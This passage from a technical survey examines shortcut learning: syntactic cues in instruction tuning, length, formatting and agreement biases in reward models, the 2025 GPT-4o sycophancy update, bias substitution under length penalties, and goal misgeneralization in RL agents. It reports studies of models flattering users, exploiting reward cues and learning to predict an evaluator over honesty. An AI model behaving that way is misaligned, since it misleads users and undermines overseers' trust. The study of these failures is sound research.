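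It is less clear whether a model prefers the same features in a prompt as in fine-tuning. In the study that measured feature strength, Qwen3-1.7B was also given the ambiguous examples in a prompt. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.63 with the fine-tuning ranking, over 32 pairs. But the model could barely do the task this way, and its preferences were about a sixth as large as after fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence either way.

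### Sentence form tied to subject matter

Researchers chose the features in these contests, but instruction tuning can also create associations that nobody planned, because training tasks on the same subject often share a few sentence patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

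To study the effect under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" so that it didn't reveal the subject. They then tested the models with altered wording and with patterns borrowed from other subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 13B model and illustrates each change with questions about Paris.

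| Wording | Illustration | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84 | 50 |

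With the training wording, using a pattern from another subject lowered the three instruction-tuned models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model lost the most. Substituting antonyms within a subject had almost no effect, so the models evidently made little use of those words' meanings. But accuracy collapsed when random words replaced the original ones, even though the sequence of parts of speech stayed the same. Sentence form alone was therefore not enough to maintain accuracy in this experiment, despite the example about Paris.

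The design also partly explains the large drop between subjects. The wording was neutral, so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply. A person told only that Paris has an established relationship with something might well be unsure what to answer. The experiment shows that the models learned to use sentence form, but not that they used it instead of a better clue.

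Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, using prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-tuning tasks. On a sentiment task reworded with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85 percent with patterns classed as belonging to the task and 48 percent with other patterns. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 36 percent. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not change on this task and fell by 3 points on an entailment task.

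These comparisons are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as belonging to the task if the model had answered correctly when the pattern had its original wording. A model will usually do better on rewordings of prompts it got right than on rewordings of prompts it got wrong, so some drop was likely whatever the cause. They also call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

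Shaib and colleagues report that an association of this kind can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so it could affect more than accuracy. They recommend using more varied sentence structures within each subject in the training data, so that a question's form is a less reliable clue to its subject.

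## Length, formatting and agreement in reward models

People who train chat assistants rarely have a correct label for each answer, so they show raters two answers to the same request, record which one the raters prefer, and fit a reward model to many such comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train a chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The intended concept, that an answer serves the person who asked, is much vaguer than entailment or subject-verb agreement, and it competes with cues as simple as the number of words. In the feature contests, the style features that won in classifiers also won in a reward model. Real preference data are harder to interpret because longer answers are sometimes better and raters themselves like some of the shortcuts.

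### How comparisons become scores

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

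Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ is the score of the chosen answer and *r*⁻ that of the rejected one. The data do not include the raters' reasons, so the model can reduce the loss by using any property that helps predict the winner.

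Suppose that in 100 pairs the model can't tell which answer is more accurate but can tell which is longer, and that raters chose the longer answer in 60 of them. If the model adds a bonus *b* to the score of the longer answer, the total loss is

−60 ln σ(*b*) − 40 ln σ(−*b*).

The loss is 69.3 with no bonus and reaches its minimum of 67.3 when σ(*b*) = 0.6, which gives *b* = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training would therefore give length a positive weight even if every rater judged only by accuracy and the accurate answers tended to be longer. A model that recognised accuracy in all 100 pairs could predict the winners without the bonus. Adding another 10,000 pairs with the same 60:40 split would leave the bonus at 0.41.

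Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a more general version for DPO, which uses a loss of the same form. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that score differences are small. For one quality feature and one length feature, their result reduces to

weight on length = (2/*β*) · (*V*q *m*ℓ − *C* *m*q) / (*V*q *V*ℓ − *C*²).

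*m*q and *m*ℓ are the average amounts by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in quality and length. *V*q and *V*ℓ are the averages of the squares of these differences, *C* is the average of their product, and *β* is a constant the trainer sets. The weight is zero only if *m*ℓ = *C* *m*q/*V*q, meaning chosen answers are longer by exactly the amount their higher quality accounts for. Apart from *β*, every quantity in the formula describes the distribution the pairs come from, so more pairs from the same source don't remove the weight.

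The formula also shows how a correction can go too far. If a trainer equalises the average lengths (*m*ℓ = 0) but better answers still tend to be longer (*C* > 0), the weight on length becomes negative. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its method for teaching a model facts from comparisons. The method cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers, but style can still gain weight through its correlation with factual content.

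### How much of the improvement was length

Researchers had noticed for years that this kind of training made answers longer, but they had mostly dismissed the change as a side effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was the first close study of it. The study trained reward models, based on Llama 7B, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt that asked for a bad answer.

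| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after reinforcement learning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
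| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. A gain within a band can't come from moving to longer answers. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared. Because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped on that dataset, they repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, but the share of the gain not due to length rose only to 15 percent. This share was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the limit on answer length.

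Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, where *L* is a target length. A chat model trained on this formula received no information about whether its answers were correct or relevant, yet it beat the starting model about as often as one trained on the learned reward did. The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models imitating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may favour long answers.

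But the judges responded to more than length. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons, while the answers trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent. That training also penalised the chat model for drifting from its original way of writing. Without the penalty, the answers grew longer and the win rates fell to 53 percent on WebGPT and 51 percent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the chat model has to add description to reach the target length. If so, length was a usable proxy for quality as long as the chat model stayed close to ordinary prose.

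The reward models relied on length far more than the data required. On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right 56 percent of the time, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, meaning the model learned little from them. It ranked a minority confidently and correctly, and in most of those the preferred answer was the longer one. In the overwhelming majority of pairs it ranked confidently but incorrectly, the preferred answer was the shorter one. We would expect these results if length was much easier to extract than quality, though Singhal and colleagues did not measure extractability.

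### A preference that weakened and sometimes reversed

Later generations of reward models still preferred longer answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard reward model trained on a public preference set from the developer Skywork, which it attributes to a learned "longer is better" rule. The correlation alone can't establish that this rule is a shortcut, because the longer answers may also have been better.

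The benchmark RM-Bench avoids this problem by giving each correct and incorrect answer three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. In its Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in its Normal pairs the styles match, and in its Hard pairs the incorrect answer is more elaborate. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same Skywork preference set. The model chose the correct answer in 88 percent of Easy pairs, 71 percent of Normal pairs and 42 percent of Hard pairs. The Normal result shows that it could often recognise the correct answer. In Hard pairs, it often favoured the more elaborate answer instead, which brought its accuracy below chance.

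Developers have since selected their training pairs more carefully. Skywork trained its second series of reward models on 26 million pairs chosen from a pool of 40 million, according to Wang and colleagues. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three models from that series, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

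All five models failed this test, but not all in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred the correct answer when padding made it longer. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded, so they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the older preference for long answers. Under the formula for the weight on length, equal average lengths can produce a penalty, which may explain the result, but no one has checked whether this happened in the Skywork data.

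Whether a reward model favours or penalises length also depends on the test. Across the varied prompts of another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model still scored longer answers somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.27. When Fein and colleagues compared many answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10 across the five models, whereas Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and answers, but a gap this large suggests that the simple preference for longer answers has become much weaker in current reward models.

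### When a longer answer is better

Length is a shortcut only when a longer answer is not a better one. A proof needs more words than a date, and an explanation that covers an exception is longer than one that omits it. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length can be legitimate because length may reflect informativeness. Length therefore differs from the word "the" in the grammar experiments, which was unrelated to the intended concept in every sentence.

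A correction that treats all length as bias can remove part of the intended concept. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections made a reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. The corrections did harm on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer the longer answer. A penalty that is the same for every prompt applies equally to these prompts and to those where the extra words are padding.

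Under Fein and colleagues' definition, a reward model has a length bias if length alone makes it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. It can still score long and short answers differently. This definition works for mathematics, where someone can pad a solution without changing whether it is correct. Adding words to advice or an essay usually changes the content, so it is much harder to vary length while holding quality fixed, and Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off is harder to measure there.

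### Cues that raters themselves reward

Some style cues are as easy to count as words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures line breaks, exclamation marks and the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Resemblance to a particular language model's writing is harder to see. Fein and colleagues measured it by calculating how probable each answer was under one model compared with a panel of others. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, so a reward model may slightly favour the style of a particular family of models.

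Raters may have good reason to prefer formatted answers, since headings and lists make a long answer easier to read. They may also choose a well-formatted answer without checking its content. The comparison records the same choice either way. If a rater prefers a wrong answer because it looks organised, the pair becomes a conflict example whose label matches the shortcut. In that case, the fault may lie in the training signal.

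Differences between raters can help a reward model separate genuine properties from spurious ones, within limits. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner can isolate the genuine properties if all raters use them and no spurious property influences every rater. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy and length, and another to accuracy and politeness. A learner that keeps only what they share will keep accuracy. If both raters also like answers that agree with them, the learner will keep agreement too, and nothing in the comparisons will distinguish it from accuracy. The proof also assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of the underlying properties and that answers and raters vary enough, so it describes a favourable case.

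Agreement with the user is probably the most important cue of this kind. A reward model is sycophantic when it scores an answer higher because the answer agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which preference models often chose answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that human raters also reward agreement.

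Fein and colleagues tested current reward models by adding a user's suggested answer to factual and mathematical questions. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when there was no suggestion. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user.

| Reward model | User wrong | User right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
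| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |

Ignorance can't explain the errors when the user was wrong, because Fein and colleagues chose questions for which the model had already identified the correct option. Each model then scored another option higher once a user suggested it. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong users. The newer models did distinguish between them, though the Allen Institute's model still sided with a wrong user more than half the time. The two Skywork models based on Qwen3 went through the same reward training, but the larger one was much less sycophantic, which suggests that the underlying language model also matters.

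OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

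OpenAI's ordinary evaluations had not revealed the problem. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. User approval had also helped to favour agreeable answers in training, so it could not be relied on to catch them. OpenAI had made several changes at once and published no experiment separating their effects, so the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

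### Changing the reward or the training pairs

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Singhal and colleagues tried this and several other changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as excluding very long answers and keeping the chat model closer to its starting point. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary training but still longer than the starting model's. The length penalty prevented the reward from improving on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it reduced the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary training only 44 percent of the time.

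Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length bias earlier, by balancing the pairs used to train the reward model. They discarded pairs from each dataset until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70 to 62 percent, but the chat model trained with it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinarily trained model in 57 percent of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was 53 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the winner in the training pairs.

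Another method, random pairing, worked better for the reward models. Singhal and colleagues marked an answer that had lost its original comparison as better, for its own question, than a winning answer to a different question. These added pairs were labelled by relevance to the prompt, without regard to length. They reduced the correlation with length on all three datasets, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without reducing accuracy. Results for the chat model were again uneven, with win rates against ordinary training of 49 percent on WebGPT, 58 percent on Stack and 44 percent on RLCD.

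Wang and colleagues kept all the original pairs but changed how much each one counted in training. They estimated how increasing a pair's weight would change the reward model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on Easy and better on Hard. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points to 57 percent, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points to 74 percent. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no help, fell by 1.5 points. The model therefore relied less on style but got no better at recognising correct content.

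Wang and colleagues used separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, which raised the score on Hard by 10.2 points and lowered the score on Easy by only 5.6. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they had not used to choose the weights, fell by 4.3 points. The weights they calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the training pairs and not just the model they were calculated for.

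### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding comparisons with no correct winner to the training data. A trainer finds two answers that are equally good but differ in length or another shortcut feature, chooses the winner at random, and mixes these ties with the ordinary pairs. The training method stays the same. If the model favours the longer answer in a tie, its loss falls when that answer wins but rises by more when it doesn't, so its expected loss on ties is lowest when it gives length no weight.

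In the example with 100 pairs, adding 100 ties means that the longer answer wins 110 comparisons out of 200. The best bonus falls from 0.41 to ln(110/90), or about 0.20. Ties contain no difference in quality, so they put no direct pressure on the weight that quality receives. For a simplified case with several shortcuts, Moya and colleagues show that the remaining weight on them, as a fraction of the original weight, is at most

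*αλ* / [*αλ* + (1 − *α*)*σ*²],

where *α* is the share of ordinary pairs, and *λ* and *σ*² measure how much the shortcuts vary between the two answers in ordinary pairs and in ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and the shortcuts vary five times as much in them, at most 38 percent of the weight remains. Ties with large differences in style are therefore the most useful.

Moya and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning a language model on invented comparisons between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92 percent of the time on similar data, 74 percent when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64 percent when the correlation was reversed. After training with ties,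 the figures were 92, 83 and 87 percent.

The model trained with ties did better when the details were misleading than when they were uninformative. This is odd, because a model that still gave the details some positive weight should have done worse. Either the weights had become negative or the two tests differed in some other way. The experiment was also artificial, because the researchers knew exactly when two hotels were equally good. Moya and colleagues describe constructing suitable ties on a large scale as an open problem, and a later paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), considers which ties to train on.

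Using ties between real answers requires someone to judge that the two are equally good. A discussion under *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the paper, considers a trainer who can only check how good an answer looks after careful inspection. Ties chosen this way can reduce the weight the model gives to how good an answer looks at a glance, but they can't correct mistakes the trainer misses even on careful inspection. This limits their use against sycophancy, because a rater who thinks an agreeable answer is better will not call it a tie with an equally accurate answer that disagrees.

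### Separating a cue inside the reward model

A developer can try to separate the shortcut from the rest of what the reward model represents instead of changing the data. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model one output for length and another for quality, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Its developers reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that a developer has to know about a shortcut before giving it its own output.

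Yang and colleagues try to avoid that requirement. Their method divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and only the causal part affects the reward. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. The two parts together must also be enough to reconstruct the original representation, which stops the method from discarding information. Yang and colleagues report better reward models and chat models on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

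The causal part may also contain features that do not cause quality. Training rewards it for predicting the raters' choices and removes predictive information from the other part. If raters tend to choose longer or more agreeable answers, both pressures favour keeping length and agreement in the causal part. The only opposing pressure is a limit on how much information the causal part may carry, which could exclude a weak cue but would probably keep a strong one.

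Fein and colleagues use a simpler correction that requires no retraining. They average the model's activations for padded answers and for concise answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1, that represents verbosity. They then replace each activation *h* with

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

which removes the component along that direction before the model calculates the reward. In the DeBERTa model, this lowered the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. It also narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in the newer models that penalised length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the corrected reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the chosen answer was correct 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent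 before, so the practical gain was small.

The same correction failed for agreement. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models agree less with mistaken users without also making them agree less with users who were right, or making them worse in some other way. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction in the models' activations as information the models need. This is plausible because a user's suggestion is often correct, and agreeing with it is then the right response, whereas padding can be irrelevant to whether a solution is correct.

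### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that reducing a reward model's reliance on one shortcut may lead reinforcement learning to exploit another shortcut correlated with the first. They call this reward bias substitution.

To test for it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four models at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

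| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model's factual accuracy fell by 15 points. The model also became more confident, and its confidence became less informative. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the deterioration. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed the harm.

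Lamparth and colleagues say confidence rises because hedges take up words and reward models favour answers without them. Fein and colleagues had tested this preference by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, and accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when only the correct answer was hedged. A length penalty therefore pushes the chat model towards the unhedged answers that the reward model already favours.

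This explains the change in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to explain a 15-point fall on TriviaQA, and shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in some other way. Fein and colleagues had also classed this reward model as overcorrected for length, so the penalty targeted a bias that had already weakened or reversed. The experiment, which covers one chat model and one reward model, is good evidence that a length penalty can do unseen damage, but weaker evidence that a shift to confidence caused that damage.

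Lamparth and colleagues also looked for links between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The models were responding to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post, so a reward for brevity could favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty produced no statistically significant change in sycophancy. A correlation between two cues therefore doesn't guarantee that one will replace the other.

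Ordinary tests of reward models can miss such shifts because they use a fixed collection of answers, while reinforcement learning leads the chat model to write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. For the proof, they construct four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test scores. After reinforcement learning, the correction succeeds cleanly in the first model, succeeds but also strengthens another bias in the second, produces a substitution in the third and overcorrects in the fourth.

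Lamparth and colleagues applied a length correction published by Huang and colleagues to five reward models. The average correlation between length and reward over all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation was negative in all four newer models after the correction. In three of them, it was further from zero than before. One reward model's accuracy at selecting the best answer to mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

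Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend training a chat model on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among a chat model's answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. They also recommend repeating the test with chat models from at least two families. The test can detect a shift only towards cues that the developer measures.

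## The same choice under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answer to a prompt. A program or a reward model gives the answer a score, called the reward, and training makes answers with above-average scores more probable. Unlike a classifier's label, the reward doesn't identify the right answer when the model gives a different one. If the policy never tries the behaviour that the intended concept calls for, the reward can't reinforce it.

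The training prompts can still be ambiguous, in which case a policy earns the same reward whether it acts on the intended property or the shortcut.

### Positive and negative film reviews

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated Lovering and colleagues' experiment with rewards in place of labels. They took a small GPT-2 model already adapted to film reviews and gave it the openings of reviews, each marked to have the intended property, the shortcut, both or neither. GPT-2 continued each opening for 48 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the text was. If *M*(*x* + *y*) is the score for prompt *x* with continuation *y*, the reward before rescaling was

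*R*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*x* + *y*) if *x* has the intended property, and −*M*(*x* + *y*) if it does not.

GPT-2 therefore had to write positive text when the intended property was present and negative text otherwise. Cruz and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The intended property was that this rating was high, and the shortcut was the word "review" after it. A counterexample had a low rating followed by "review".

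The table shows four of the six sentiment tasks. The ratio is the relative extractability defined earlier, which is above 1 when the intended property is easier to extract. The last column gives the share of counterexamples in training at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts that contain only the shortcut.

| Intended property | Shortcut | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
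| Begins with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |
| Says "film", not "movie" | Begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | Contains "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

Without counterexamples, the reward on conflict examples increased with the ratio across the six tasks. The same was true for a larger GPT-2 and for four toxicity tasks. The objection that extractability and use are two measurements of the same behaviour is somewhat weaker here, because Cruz and colleagues measured extractability by training a classifier on labels, and use by what GPT-2 wrote after training on rewards.

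The 50 percent figure for counting spaces should be read differently from the others, because GPT-2 gave up the shortcut but probably didn't learn to count spaces. Cruz and colleagues saw the reward on prompts with both properties drop sharply in this task, and suggest that GPT-2 had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. If a share *p* of the training prompts are counterexamples and the rest are split equally between "both" and "neither", a policy that always writes negative text is right on (1 + *p*)/2 of them. A policy that follows the shortcut is right on 1 − *p*, which is smaller once *p* exceeds one third. At 50 percent, always writing negative text is right on three quarters of the prompts, compared with half for the shortcut.

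Results were also mixed on prompts that had the intended property without the shortcut, a combination missing from training. GPT-2 did well on them in the dash task even without counterexamples, and in the rating task it improved as the share of counterexamples rose. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples did not reliably help. Even with counterexamples, the training data fit the rule "write positive text only if both properties are present". Cruz and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2 may have treated the three groups it had seen as separate cases.

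They found a similar problem when they trained a small transformer from scratch to continue sequences of digits. When the intended property was hard to extract, the policy did worse on the missing combination than Lovering and colleagues' classifiers had. Reinforcement learning may therefore make it harder to infer the intended rule from incomplete evidence, though the two studies also used different networks.

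This small workshop study tested only six pairs of artificial properties, so it can't establish a general law. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither property. They argue that developers similarly keep only successful models, but the results therefore describe only training runs that had partly succeeded.

### From a cue to a goal

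GPT-2 used a property of the prompt to choose between two kinds of text. An agent that takes many steps can also learn which outcome to pursue, and its training can leave the intended outcome ambiguous too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a standard example, in which an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game instead learned to go to the end of the level. The two goals were strongly correlated during training but not afterwards.

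*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines this kind of failure as competently pursuing an undesired goal despite a correct specification from the designers. The competence requirement excludes agents that have only lost an ability, such as one that wanders aimlessly in a new environment. One can check for competence by scoring the agent on the suspected goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this in simple games and found that agents that did badly on the intended goal could still pursue the suspected one, even though they had never been rewarded for it.

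In an example from DeepMind (2022), an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow another agent that knew the order. When the other agent visited them in the wrong order, the learner kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received.

The same ambiguity can arise when the intended goal is honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. An agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. The proof doesn't establish how likely this outcome is.

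### How an earlier goal affects a later one

Developers usually train language models in several stages, so a model may enter a new stage with goals or habits from the last one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that were image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters rather than pretrained language models. Each agent started from random weights and learned to navigate mazes.

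The mazes were eight-by-eight grids, each with a goal object such as a red cross. The agent received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. An agent that always sees a red cross can learn to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses, since all three earn the same reward. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

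The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and the scores predicted the preferred object in 90 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Whether an agent preferred red therefore depended on the shape it competed with, as in the contests between text features.

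Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a property, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more strongly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a fixed level *c*. If colour and shape are equally easy to learn, each of them gains half of the shortfall:

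gain = (*c* − current value of the goal) / 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | *c*/2 | *c*/2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3*c*/4 | *c*/2 | *c*/4 |
| Red cross only | *c*/2 | 0 | *c*/2 |

When the second stage begins, the agent already approaches the red cross because it is red, so there is less left to learn about its shape. The second-stage mazes contain no diamonds, so nothing lowers the value of diamonds. Brown and Young's full model lets some properties gain more than others and lets training on one property affect another. Its fitted learning strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls.

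They then fitted the model to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Its average error (a measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices) was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that left out the first stage and 0.368 for random guessing. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well, at 0.153. Earlier training therefore mattered a good deal, but the order of the goals explained little of the overall variation, despite having clear effects when two goals shared a property.

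These results come from one kind of network and one run per agent, and Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the network's design. The agents also had no concepts available before their first stage. The experiment shows how one goal can interfere with learning another, but it can't show whether pretraining on language would have the same effect.

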